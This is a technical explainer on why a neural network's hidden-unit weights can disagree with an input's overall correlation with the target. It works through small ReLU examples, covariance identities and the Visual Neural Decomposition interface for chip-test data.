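# Why a hidden unit's weights can disagree with the overall correlation between an input and the target

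## What weights, contributions and correlations each measure

An artificial neural network uses a list of numbers, its inputs, to predict another number, the target. It does this through hidden units, also called nodes or neurons. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The network then combines the units' outputs into its prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are close to the targets in a data set.

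People who want to know what a trained network has learned often check which inputs each hidden unit weights heavily, and with which sign. Researchers do this with small networks trained on tabular data, and have recently returned to it with language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Many researchers had adopted these separate tools because they thought neurons were too hard to interpret.

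Interpreting a hidden unit on its own can be misleading, because the unit can have a large positive weight on an input that has no correlation, or even a negative one, with the target across the whole data set. This can happen even when the network predicts perfectly.

The smallest example has one input, x, which takes any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The target is |x|, the absolute value of x. Two hidden units are enough. One computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and their sum is |x|. Trained networks do learn this solution. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a network with six hidden units that learned the absolute values of three inputs, with a "positive side" neuron and a "negative side" neuron for each.

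From the unit max(0, x) alone, a reader would conclude that the target rises with x. This is true wherever the unit is active, and the correlation between x and the target there is +1. Over the whole data set the correlation is 0, because the target's fall on the left half cancels its rise on the right.

### The quantities on one small network

A network with one layer of hidden units follows two formulas, here in the notation that Knittel, Lalama and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets*, use for their interface for exploring data through hidden units:

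hᵢ = s(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

prediction = Σ vᵢ hᵢ

Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ is the list of unit i's weights on them, bᵢ is a constant (the bias), hᵢ is the unit's output, and vᵢ is the number that multiplies this output in the prediction. The fixed function s never falls as its argument rises, so raising an input with a positive weight never lowers the unit's output. This makes a single unit much easier to understand than the whole model. Knittel and colleagues use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the |x| network uses max(0, ·), usually called ReLU.

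The **input weight** is the entry of wᵢ for one input, and the **output weight** is vᵢ. Their product is the **path weight**, the signed strength of the route from that input through that unit to the prediction. The sign of an input weight means little without the output weight, since a unit that responds to high x and has a negative output weight lowers the prediction when x is high. The size of an input weight can mislead too. Multiplying all of a ReLU unit's input weights, and its bias if it has one, by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the model unchanged, as noted in the article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. This rescaling doesn't change the path weight.

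A unit with large weights is not necessarily important. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compared the average size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with the neuron's effect on the network's performance. The two had almost no correlation in a network trained without a penalty on large weights and with just enough neurons for its task (about 50). With an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights towards zero, the correlation was high regardless of the number of neurons.

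A unit's **contribution** is vᵢhᵢ, the amount it adds to the prediction for one data item. The output hᵢ alone can't show which way the unit pushes the prediction, because a ReLU's output is never negative. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, measured how much this matters in an image classifier. On 100 images, they switched off filters (groups of units that share weights) one by one and recorded the drop in the score for the top label. The filters' raw activations had a correlation of only 0.07 with that drop. Activation times gradient, which takes account of the path from the unit to the output, had a correlation of 0.92, though they warn that switching off one filter at a time favors this measure. Their own measure, which follows the effect of the inputs through each unit, had a correlation of 0.79.

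A **unit's cases** are the data items for which the unit is active or contributes noticeably. The **within-unit correlation** is the correlation between an input and the target over those cases only, or with extra weight on them. The **overall correlation** is the correlation over the whole data set. Correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely the points follow a rising or falling straight line. A correlation of 0 rules out only a linear trend. For example, if x is distributed symmetrically around 0, its correlation with |x| is 0, even though x determines |x|.

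The **local slope** is the change in the prediction per small change in one input, at one data item. With ReLU units, it equals the sum of that input's path weights through the units active at that item. For |x|, it is +1 at every positive x and −1 at every negative x.

| | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weight | +1 | −1 | – |
| Output weight | +1 | +1 | – |
| Path weight | +1 | −1 | sum 0 |
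| Contribution at x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | prediction 0.5 |
| Contribution at x = −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | prediction 0.8 |
| Correlation of x with the target | +1 (where x > 0) | −1 (where x < 0) | 0 (all data) |

### One input alone, or with the others held fixed

With a single input, the disagreement comes entirely from the bend in the function. Real data sets have many inputs, so the distinction between marginal and conditional association, familiar from ordinary regression, also matters. A marginal association is the relationship between an input and the target when the other inputs are ignored, while a conditional association is the relationship that remains after accounting for them.

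OpenIntro's textbook chapter *Inference for linear regression with multiple predictors* uses data from 26 students, who reported how much money was in their coin dish, how many coins it held, and how many of these were "low coins", meaning coins worth less than a 25-cent quarter. When the number of low coins is the only predictor, each additional low coin is associated with about 2 cents more in the dish, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.7). Once the regression also includes the total number of coins, each additional low coin is associated with 16 cents less (p < 0.0001).

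Both figures are correct. If the total number of coins is fixed, each additional low-value coin replaces a quarter, so the dish is worth less. But when the total varies, dishes with more low-value coins tend to hold more coins overall, which adds enough value to cancel the loss.

An input weight is similar to the 16-cent figure. It is the amount a unit's weighted sum changes when one input rises by 1 and the unit's other inputs stay fixed, and training set it with all those other inputs and all the other units present. The overall correlation corresponds to the 2-cent figure. Because the weight and the correlation measure different things, they need not have the same sign.

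In the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Multiple linear regression* (2012), the statistician Terence Speed calls the phrase "held fixed" simplistic because it sometimes makes no sense. For example, nobody can change a variable while holding its square fixed. He says instead that a coefficient measures how one variable responds on average to change in another, after allowing for simultaneous linear change in a third, in the data at hand. He also cites Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey's warning that a coefficient depends on "what else is offered as part of the fit". A hidden unit's weight therefore depends on many other parts of the fit.

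Neither marginal nor conditional association implies the other. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show this with two small examples in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. In one, the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips comes up heads, so the two flips together determine the target but either one alone carries no information about it. In the other, the target equals a first input, and a second input is a noisy copy of the first. The copy is associated with the target on its own but adds no information once the original is known. Ewald and colleagues count information of any kind as association, so by their definition x and |x| are associated despite their zero correlation. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for rating inputs, describes conditional association as the incremental value of an input when the others are already available, and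 as substantially harder to estimate than marginal association.

### Three questions about a unit

Someone interpreting a hidden unit may want to know what the unit computes, what the whole model does with an input, or which relationships hold in the data. A weight gives direct information only about what the unit computes.

A second network uses three units to reproduce the target |x| exactly on the range from −1 to 1, as 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1. The last unit is a constant, with an input weight of 0 and a bias of 1. The unit max(0, x + 1) is active over the whole range and has a path weight of −1. That weight correctly describes the unit, but a reader who took it for a finding about the data would report that the target falls as x rises. This is wrong for half of the data, and the overall correlation does not support it.

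Adding up the path weights does not solve this problem. A method that Olden and colleagues published in 2004 sums the products of input and output weights over all hidden units and keeps the signs, as R Documentation's *olden* explains. The sum for x is 0 in the two-unit network and +1 in the three-unit network, although the two networks make the same prediction for every data item. The sums can differ in this way because the method ignores biases and activation functions, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes. The method also doesn't use the data. Restricting x to values between 0 and 1 raises its overall correlation with |x| to +1 without changing any of the weights.

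A model can also depend on an input that carries no information about the target, or fail to depend on one that does. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one input from an exact copy of it, for a target unrelated to either, so the prediction is always 0. Shuffling the values of one of the two inputs among the data items raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, which shows that the model depends on that input.

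Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example of the reverse in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index. They then used two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for each prediction among the variables, including body mass index. The interventional version, which breaks the links between variables, gave body mass index no credit. The observational version keeps those links and gave it some credit, because people with a high index differ in the inputs the model uses.

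Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data. A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the bank's model uses the inputs. When the researchers reset applicants' inputs to the average in the order of the interventional ranking, the predicted risk of default fell much faster than with the observational ranking. For a biologist looking for important genes, the relationships in the data matter more. In a test with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one.

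People who interpret hidden units divide in the same way. Knittel and colleagues train a network to learn about a data set and have little interest in the network itself, while Arora and colleagues want to trace what a language model computes. The same weight is weaker evidence about the data than about the model, because any conclusion about the data also depends on the rest of the model and on how well the model fits the data.

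### Why a contribution is a local explanation

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global ones, which focus on data sets. Weights stay the same for every data item, but contributions vary. For example, the unit max(0, x) adds 0.5 to the prediction at x = 0.5, 0.9 at x = 0.9, and nothing at any negative x. A contribution is therefore a local explanation of the prediction for one data item.

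The same holds when one divides a prediction among inputs instead of units. A curved function is nearly straight close to a given data item, so one can multiply each input's local slope by its difference from a reference value and treat the product as that input's share. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) does this for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample, a low cement content and a below-average age account for the low prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. Slag might not help in another mix, since the slope may differ there. In the |x| network, with 0 as the reference, the input's share is +0.5 both at x = 0.5 (+1 × 0.5) and at x = −0.5 (−1 × −0.5), although the slopes are opposite.

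A unit's average contribution depends on which items are included. For max(0, x), the mean contribution is 0.5 over the cases where the unit is active and 0.25 over all the data. Similarly, the within-unit correlation of +1 describes only the positive half of the range. Samek and colleagues observe that some neurons in deep networks activate for only a few data points, while others apply more globally. If a unit is active for one item in fifty, a perfect correlation over its cases is compatible with any trend among the other forty-nine.

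## Visual Neural Decomposition, an interface built on hidden units

Knittel and colleagues built Visual Neural Decomposition, an interface that shows each hidden unit with the data items it helps to predict. The interface encourages people to read units one at a time, and its designers warn that findings from a single unit may not hold over the whole data set.

The project began with engineers who look for faults in newly made chips. A research fellow at a large maker of chip-testing equipment told the group that test data can have hundreds of variables, but usually fewer than half a dozen matter for a given problem. Several unrelated faults can each raise the same error measurement, and some of them affect only a small fraction of the tests. Engineers were searching for these faults in grids of scatter plots, which was slow.

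In Visual Neural Decomposition, an analyst chooses a target, and the system trains a network to predict it from all the other variables. Each hidden unit is a candidate explanation for some of the high target values. The system doesn't aim for accurate predictions, but Knittel and colleagues take consistently low accuracy as a sign that the inputs have little or no relationship with the target.

### The network and which units get a card

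The system takes logarithms where needed, then scales every variable, including the target, to the range from 0 to 1. It replaces missing values with 0, so a missing value looks the same as the lowest value. The network has a single layer of sigmoid units, and its prediction is the sum of their contributions, Σ vᵢhᵢ. Unlike most networks, it does not add a constant (an output bias) to this sum.

The omission matters because a sigmoid's output is never negative. Without a constant to lift the sum, the prediction can be high only if at least one unit with a positive output weight is active. Knittel and colleagues call these units positive nodes and give each one a panel, called a card, in the interface. Units with negative output weights can only lower the prediction, so they get no card. An analyst who wants to explain low values reverses the target and trains a new network.

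Each hidden unit still has its own bias. A unit with a large positive bias and small input weights is active for every item, so it replaces the missing constant. A penalty during training, described below, discourages such units.

### Which items a card covers

A prediction can be low even when a positive unit is active. Knittel and colleagues give the example of a target that peaks when its only input is 0.5 and is low when the input is near 0 or 1. A sigmoid unit with a positive input weight can model the rise, but its output can't fall as the input increases further. The network therefore needs another unit, with a negative output weight, that becomes active above 0.5 and cancels the positive unit's effect. If the positive unit's card covered every item for which the unit is active, it would include many items with low targets.

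The system instead gives each unit a score for each data item:

score = (1/Z) · hᵢ · min(prediction, vᵢhᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ

The sum in the denominator covers only the units with positive output weights. Knittel and colleagues call this score the unit's contribution, but "contribution score" keeps it apart from the plain contribution vᵢhᵢ. It has four parts:

- The output hᵢ makes the score small whenever the unit is inactive.
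- The numerator is the unit's contribution, capped at the prediction. If negative units cancel most of the contribution, the cap lowers the score.
- The denominator is the combined contribution of all the positive units, so the score falls when other units do most of the work.
- Z rescales the result so that the unit's highest score is 1.

For example, suppose a unit has an output of 0.8 and an output weight of 1, and another positive unit adds 0.2. If no negative unit is active, the prediction is 1 and the score before rescaling is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1 = 0.64. If a negative unit subtracts 0.7, the prediction drops to 0.3 and the score drops to 0.8 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.24, even though the unit's own output is still 0.8.

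The following table applies the score to a target that peaks at 0.5. The positive unit is s(20(x − 0.25)) with an output weight of +1, and the inhibiting unit is s(20(x − 0.75)) with an output weight of −1, where s is the sigmoid.

| x | Positive unit's output | Inhibiting unit's output | Prediction | Positive unit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
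| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The score correctly picks out the items around 0.5, but those items show no positive correlation between x and the target to match the unit's path weight of +20. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the target equals the prediction, the overall correlation between x and the target is 0. It is also 0 when each item counts in proportion to its score, because the scores are symmetric around 0.5. Among the items for which the unit's output is above 0.5, the correlation is negative, because the target falls over more of that range than it rises. The positive weight shows only that the unit switches on as x increases.

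The score depends on the network's prediction, not on the true target. But the card displays the true target values, so an analyst can see when a unit has a high score for items whose targets are low.

### How a card orders the inputs

With hundreds of inputs, a card has to put the important ones first. The size of the weight isn't enough, because an input that is close to 0 adds almost nothing to a unit's weighted sum, whatever its weight. Knittel and colleagues therefore multiply the size of the weight by an average value of the input:

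rank of input k = |wᵢₖ| × weighted average of xₖ

For an input with a positive weight, each data item counts in proportion to the unit's contribution score c, so the result measures how much the input adds to the weighted sum when the unit is contributing. For an input with a negative weight, each item counts in proportion to 1 − c, so the result measures how much the input reduces the weighted sum when the unit is not contributing.

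On one card from the chip-testing data, an input with a weight of 1.66 and an average of 0.99 ranks above an input with a weight of −2.78 and an average of 0.53. The second weight is larger in magnitude, but multiplying each weight's magnitude by the input's average gives 1.64 for the first input and 1.47 for the second.

A weakness of the ranking is that an input can rank high because its average is high, even if it does not distinguish the unit's cases from the rest. Suppose an input is about 0.9 for nearly every item and has a weight of +5. Its rank is 4.5, although it does little more than add a constant. If the analyst had coded the same variable in reverse, its value would be about 0.1 and its weight −5. With the bias adjusted, the unit would compute the same thing, but the input's rank would be only 0.5.

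### How training pushes units to specialize

A network can make good predictions with units that are hard to read. Knittel and colleagues illustrate this with a target that is high when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is high. If A and B are always 0 or 1, there are four cases, and two quite different pairs of units can predict all of them:

| A | B | Target | A-or-B unit (output weight +1) | A-and-B unit (output weight −1) | A-only unit (output weight +1) | B-only unit (output weight +1) |
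|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One network subtracts the A-and-B unit from the A-or-B unit, and only the A-or-B unit gets a card. Its weights on A and B are both positive, but the two items on its card each have one input high and the other low. The card mixes two situations that an analyst would want to see separately. The other network adds the A-only unit to the B-only unit, and each gets a card that shows one situation.

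To favor the A-only and B-only units, Knittel and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. They call it homogeneous regularization. For one data item with target y, the loss is

L = ½ (prediction − y)² + ½ β Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ²

The left-hand term is the usual squared error. In the penalty, aᵢ is 1 when a positive unit is active on an item whose target is below a threshold the analyst sets, or when a negative unit is active on an item whose target is at or above that threshold, and 0 otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

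The A-or-B unit is active when A and B are both 1. The target is low for that item and the unit's output weight is positive, so the network receives a penalty of β/2. The A-only and B-only units are never active when the target is low, so they receive no penalty. Both networks predict equally well, so the penalty makes training favor the one with the A-only and B-only units.

Specialized units also make it normal for weights to disagree with the overall correlation. If the A-only unit computes s(20A − 20B − 10) and the B-only unit computes s(−20A + 20B − 10), their outputs match the table to within 0.0001. With output weights of +1, A has a path weight of +20 through the A-only unit and −20 through the B-only unit. If the four cases are equally likely, the target is the same as in the earlier example of two coin flips, so the overall correlation between A and the target is 0.

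Both weights are correct, because as A increases, the target rises when B is low and falls when B is high. But an analyst who reads just the A-only card could easily conclude that A raises the target in general.

In this example, it is also unclear what a correlation "within" a unit refers to. The A-only unit is active in only one of the four cases, so A doesn't vary among the unit's cases and can't be correlated with the target there. Over all four cases, A has a correlation of +0.58 with the A-only unit's output and −0.58 with the B-only unit's output. These correlations show which items activate a unit, but they don't directly measure how the target changes with A.

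### Reading a card for the car data

The top of each card shows the unit's output weight, average output and average contribution score. A red bar shows how many of the items with high targets the unit covers, and a blue bar shows the same for items with low targets. Ideally the blue bar is short. A small histogram shows either the target values of the items the unit covers or which high-target items it covers, so that analysts can tell whether two cards explain the same items.

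Below this, the card lists the inputs in order of rank, each with its weight and average value. It leaves out any input whose rank is less than 5% of the highest. Each input has a histogram that weights data items by the unit's contribution score. The bars are red where the target is above the threshold and blue where it is below, or they use up to ten colors for finer detail. Cards that cover many high-target items and relatively few low-target ones appear first.

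Knittel and colleagues demonstrate the cards on a 1983 data set about cars, with horsepower as the target and its median as the threshold. On one card, engine displacement (the volume of the cylinders) ranks highest, with a weight of 3.026, and acceleration comes next. They read the signs of the weights directly, taking the positive weight on car mass as a sign that heavier cars have more horsepower, and the negative weight on acceleration as a sign that cars with shorter acceleration times do too. The histograms support this reading for displacement, since their colors change almost evenly from blue to red as displacement increases.

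Analysts can also draw each item on the card as a line across parallel axes, one for each variable, and gradually fade in the items the card leaves out. Another unit covers heavy American cars from the early 1970s, all with high horsepower. Knittel and colleagues note that this pattern is hard to see in a plot of the whole data set.

### Why the cards need a warning

Immediately after interpreting the signs of the weights in the car example, Knittel and colleagues add that the patterns on a single card "do not necessarily mean that there is an overall statistical correlation" between those inputs and horsepower. Knittel (2022) repeats the warning in *Large-Scale Analysis of Textual and Multivariate Data Combining Machine Learning and Visualization*, a dissertation that describes the system in more detail.

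The warning is easy to overlook in the car example because the signs match what most people would expect of cars in general. In a survey of voters, the group used the cards to find a combination of answers associated with support for a candidate, although two of those answers were each associated with less support when taken alone.

Several parts of the design make such conflicts likely. A card gives weight only to items with a high prediction, so it leaves out most of the items that would show whether the target is also high elsewhere. Units with negative output weights have no cards, so in the example with a peak at 0.5, an analyst would see the positive unit's weight of +20 but not the unit that cancels it. The training penalty also favors networks that split the high targets into separate situations, in which the same input may need weights of opposite sign.

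An input can also be missing from every card despite having a strong overall correlation with the target. Knittel and colleagues point out that if one input alone predicts the target perfectly, the system will probably not pick up others that carry the same information.

In explaining the ranking, the original paper ambiguously describes an input with a positive weight as one "with a positive correlation". Knittel's dissertation specifies that the correlation is with the unit's output. That correlation can differ from the one with the target, because a unit's output can rise while the target falls, as in the example with a peak at 0.5.

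### Tests on artificial data

To check that the cards can reveal patterns involving more than two variables, Knittel and colleagues generated 27,000 rows with three inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target was

y = min(|a − b|, |b − c|, |c − a|)

The target reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when one input is 0, one is 0.5 and one is 1. About 12% of the rows have a target above the threshold of 0.25, and 0.8% have a target above 0.4.

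No input has an overall correlation with this target. Replacing a, b and c with 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − c leaves the target unchanged, so if it tends to rise with an input in some rows, it tends to fall equally in others. Scatter plots of pairs of inputs show that the target is 0 whenever two of them are equal, but not which combinations make it high. One of the cards did show such a combination, with high targets when b was low, c was high and a was near 0.5.

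Knittel and colleagues count three such patterns and show a card for each, but there are six, because swapping the low input with the high one gives the same target. If each of the three cards shows one arrangement, as the one they describe does, together they cover only half of the high targets. This matters for reading the weights because a card for low b and high c suggests that the target rises with c, while a card for high b and low c would suggest that it falls as c rises.

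Knittel's dissertation reports a different test, which measured how much the training penalty helps. The data had 2,000 items and ten inputs, six of which were noise. The target was the larger of |a − b| and a second quantity, which equaled d when c was above 0.9 and 0 otherwise. This gives three patterns to find: high a with low b, high b with low a, and a straight-line relationship with d that appears in only about a tenth of the data. Knittel trained ten networks for each setting and counted how many revealed each pattern.

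With four or more hidden units, every run revealed both patterns in a and b, even without the penalty. With only two units and no penalty, each of them appeared in just three runs out of ten. The pattern in d was much harder to find:

| Hidden units | Runs that revealed the pattern in d, β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
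| 6 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Knittel concludes that analysts don't need to find one exact setting, which is true for networks with at least four units and a fairly strong penalty. Outside that range, analysts can miss a real pattern, and they couldn't tell from the remaining cards that it was missing. If the penalty is too strong, the network no longer learns to predict the target.

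In one failed run, the cards correctly ranked a and b as the most important inputs, but their histograms had no clear interpretation. A correct ranking therefore does not guarantee that the unit represents a single, readable situation.

### Chip data, user feedback and later work

The group's industrial partner supplied 2,049 measurements of a clock chip, with 43 variables. The target was jitter, unwanted variation in the timing of the clock signal. Jitter was above the acceptable limit in about 18% of the measurements.

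The three top-ranked cards covered mostly different measurements. On one, a combination of the two most important inputs almost always went with excessive jitter and accounted for about half of all such cases. On another, a single input was enough to pick out 11 measurements with high jitter. The remaining card was less conclusive because its unit also covered several measurements within the limit. Knittel and colleagues suggest that the chip may be unstable under those conditions. They do not report testing these conditions on other chips, and they advise analysts to run statistical tests before generalizing from a card.

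The only user feedback came from a research fellow at the company, after the group showed him an early version of the system with results from the company's own data. He was impressed and expected it to help engineers find problematic conditions, but he said the histograms took time to understand. He also asked for an adjustable threshold and a way to select items by the values of their variables, and the group added both.

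This is useful feedback on whether the tool fits an engineer's work. It doesn't show whether people interpret the cards correctly, because nobody asked the expert to draw conclusions from a card and then checked those conclusions against the data. Two years later, the dissertation reports only the same session.

Later work on the approach has come from people connected with the original project. In *Intelligent Methods for Test and Reliability*, Amrouch, Anders and colleagues describe a research program at the University of Stuttgart funded by Advantest, the equipment maker that also partly funded Visual Neural Decomposition. They cite the system, without evaluating it, as an example of a neural network method that is fast enough for interactive use and produces results engineers can inspect visually. They plan to use such methods in a larger workflow for chip testing. Lalama, Knittel and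 colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Analysis of Post-Silicon Validation Data*, presented another tool with jitter as the example target, which lets engineers set thresholds to sort test cases into passed, neutral and failed. No other group appears to have adopted the unit cards or tested how well people read them.

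## How unit weights add up to an overall correlation

Each card in Visual Neural Decomposition shows the weights of one unit. To check whether those weights agree with an input's overall correlation, an analyst has to combine all the units. An exact formula expresses the overall covariance as a sum of shares, one from each unit, and these shares can have opposite signs.

### The covariance identity

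The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, so the two always have the same sign. Covariance is easier to work with here because the covariance of an input with a sum equals the sum of its covariances with the parts. The prediction is the sum of the contributions vᵢhᵢ, so for any input xₖ

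cov(xₖ, prediction) = Σᵢ vᵢ cov(xₖ, hᵢ)

An output bias makes no difference because a constant has zero covariance with any variable. The identity holds for any activation function and any data set, however strongly the inputs are correlated. In a deeper network, it holds for the units of the last hidden layer.

The overall correlation is with the target, though, and the network may not predict the target perfectly. The target equals the prediction plus an error, which adds one term:

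cov(xₖ, target) = Σᵢ vᵢ cov(xₖ, hᵢ) + cov(xₖ, error)

The error term is small when the network predicts well. Its effect on the correlation can't exceed the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the target. If the errors have 10% of the target's variance, the limit is √0.1, or about 0.32. That is large enough to change the sign of a weak correlation, so an analyst should compute the term rather than assume it is zero.

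Suppose training reaches a minimum of the squared error with no penalty on the weights, and at least one ReLU unit with a nonzero output weight is active for every training item. Then the errors on the training data have exactly zero correlation with each of that unit's inputs, as in ordinary regression. This no longer holds if training stops early or includes a penalty on the weights.

### Where a single weight can mislead

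The identity contains unit outputs but no input weights. If the inputs follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, Stein's lemma brings the weights in. For a single input with mean 0 and variance 1, the lemma states that E[x g(x)] = E[g′(x)] for any reasonably smooth function g, where E stands for the average and g′ for the slope. It follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal density φ(x) is −xφ(x). With several inputs, each average slope counts in proportion to a covariance:

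cov(xₖ, g(x)) = Σⱼ Cov(xₖ, xⱼ) E[∂g/∂xⱼ]

A unit computes s(zᵢ), where zᵢ is its weighted sum including the bias, so its slope with respect to xⱼ is s′(zᵢ)wᵢⱼ. Substituting this for every unit gives

cov(xₖ, prediction) = Σᵢ vᵢ E[s′(zᵢ)] Σⱼ Cov(xₖ, xⱼ) wᵢⱼ

The single weight wᵢₖ is one term in this double sum, and it can mislead for three reasons:

- **Other units.** The outer sum runs over all units, and their parts can cancel.
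- **Other inputs.** The inner sum includes the unit's weights on every input that is correlated with xₖ. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a ReLU unit without a bias gives them weights of +1 and −2. The covariance of the first input with the unit's output is ½ × (1 − 1.6) = −0.3, although its weight is positive. Suppressors, inputs that a model uses only to remove noise from others, get their weights through such correlations.
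- **How often the unit responds.** The factor E[s′(zᵢ)] is the average slope of the activation function. For a ReLU unit it is the fraction of items for which the unit is active. If x is a single normal input with variance 1, max(0, x − 2) is active for 2.3% of items. With an output weight of +10, the unit adds only 0.23 to the covariance. A unit with a path weight of −0.5 that is active for practically every item subtracts 0.5, so the overall correlation is negative.

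For inputs that aren't normal, the covariance identity is still exact, but the Gaussian form is only an approximation. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the covariance between x and max(0, x − 0.5) is 0.052, but the Gaussian form gives 0.083. It is too high because the unit responds only near the edge of the range, where a slope affects the covariance less than in the middle.

### Units that cancel one another

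The target |x| has only one input, so it isolates the effect of other units. With x again spread evenly between −1 and 1, the covariance of x with max(0, x) is ½∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6, and its covariance with max(0, −x) is −1/6. Both output weights are +1, so the covariance of x with |x| is 1/6 − 1/6 = 0.

Tripling the second output weight changes the target to max(0, x) + 3 max(0, −x). The first unit still has a path weight of +1 and a share of +1/6. The second unit's share is now −1/2, so the total is −1/3. Dividing this total by the variance of x, 1/3, gives a slope of −1 for the best-fitting straight line, and the correlation is about −0.71. Someone who looked only at the first unit's weight would get the sign of the overall trend wrong.

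The next table adds the three-unit version of |x| from earlier and a network whose path weights add up to a positive number even though the correlation is negative.

| Prediction | Path weights | Sum of path weights | Shares of the covariance | Overall slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | +1, −1 | 0 | +1/6, −1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, x) + 3 max(0, −x) | +1, −3 | −2 | +1/6, −1/2 | −1 | −0.71 |
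| 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1 | +2, −1 | +1 | +1/3, −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x + 1) | +3, −2 | +1 | +1/2, −2/3 | −1/2 | −0.55 |

In the last network, max(0, x + 1) is active over the whole range of x and max(0, x) over half of it. The first unit therefore has a larger effect on the covariance, even though its path weight is smaller.

Real data can look much like |x|. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) plot almost five years of daily electricity demand in Madrid against temperature. Demand is high on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of air conditioning. They trained a network on these data and calculated its local slope for temperature on each day. The slope was negative at low temperatures and positive at high ones. A unit that models summer demand can therefore have a strong positive path weight for temperature, and one that models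 winter demand can have a strong negative one. Neither weight would show the sign of the overall correlation, which depends on how many cold and hot days the data contain and how steep the curve is on each side.

### Scores that give each input one number

Researchers have long wanted to summarize a network's weights with one number per input. The two best-known scores treat cancellation in opposite ways.

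Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, uses absolute values, so nothing can cancel. It works out what fraction of each unit's total input weight belongs to input k, then multiplies this by the size of the unit's output weight and adds up the results:

Gₖ = Σᵢ |vᵢ| · |wᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

Dividing Gₖ by the total for all inputs turns it into a percentage. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study on the processing of plant material, uses this version. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which concerns radon levels in an underground laboratory, instead puts the output weight in both the numerator and the denominator of each unit's fraction, so it cancels out and a unit with an output weight near zero counts as much as any other. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient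 Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* lists the missing output weight and the absolute values as the two drawbacks of Garson's original algorithm.

The connection-weight sum of Olden and colleagues keeps the signs:

Cₖ = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢₖ

If the activation function is linear, with s(z) = z, this sum is the input's coefficient in the whole model. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* describes this case, in which the linear coefficients directly give each input's effect. Even then, the sum is a conditional effect, meaning the effect of the input with the other inputs held fixed, so it can differ in sign from the overall correlation.

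With a nonlinear activation function, the sum of the path weights also leaves out the factor E[s′(zᵢ)]. In the network above with path weights of +10 and −0.5, the sum is +9.5 although the overall correlation is negative.

To compare the two scores, one needs at least two inputs, because Garson's algorithm always gives a single input 100%. Let the target be |x| + 0.5u, where u is another input, independent of x and also spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network

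max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 0.5 max(0, u + 1) − 0.5

computes this target exactly. The two inputs are equally important in one clear sense, since |x| and 0.5u each account for half of the target's variance.

| | x | u |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's variance | 50% | 50% |
| Overall correlation with the target | 0 | +0.71 |
| Connection-weight sum | 0 | +0.5 |
| Garson's score, with output weights | 80% | 20% |
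| Garson's score, output weights cancel | 67% | 33% |

In this example, the connection-weight sum matches the sign of the correlations but doesn't show that the network uses x. Garson's score does show this, but it can't show the direction of x's effect, and here it overstates x's importance.

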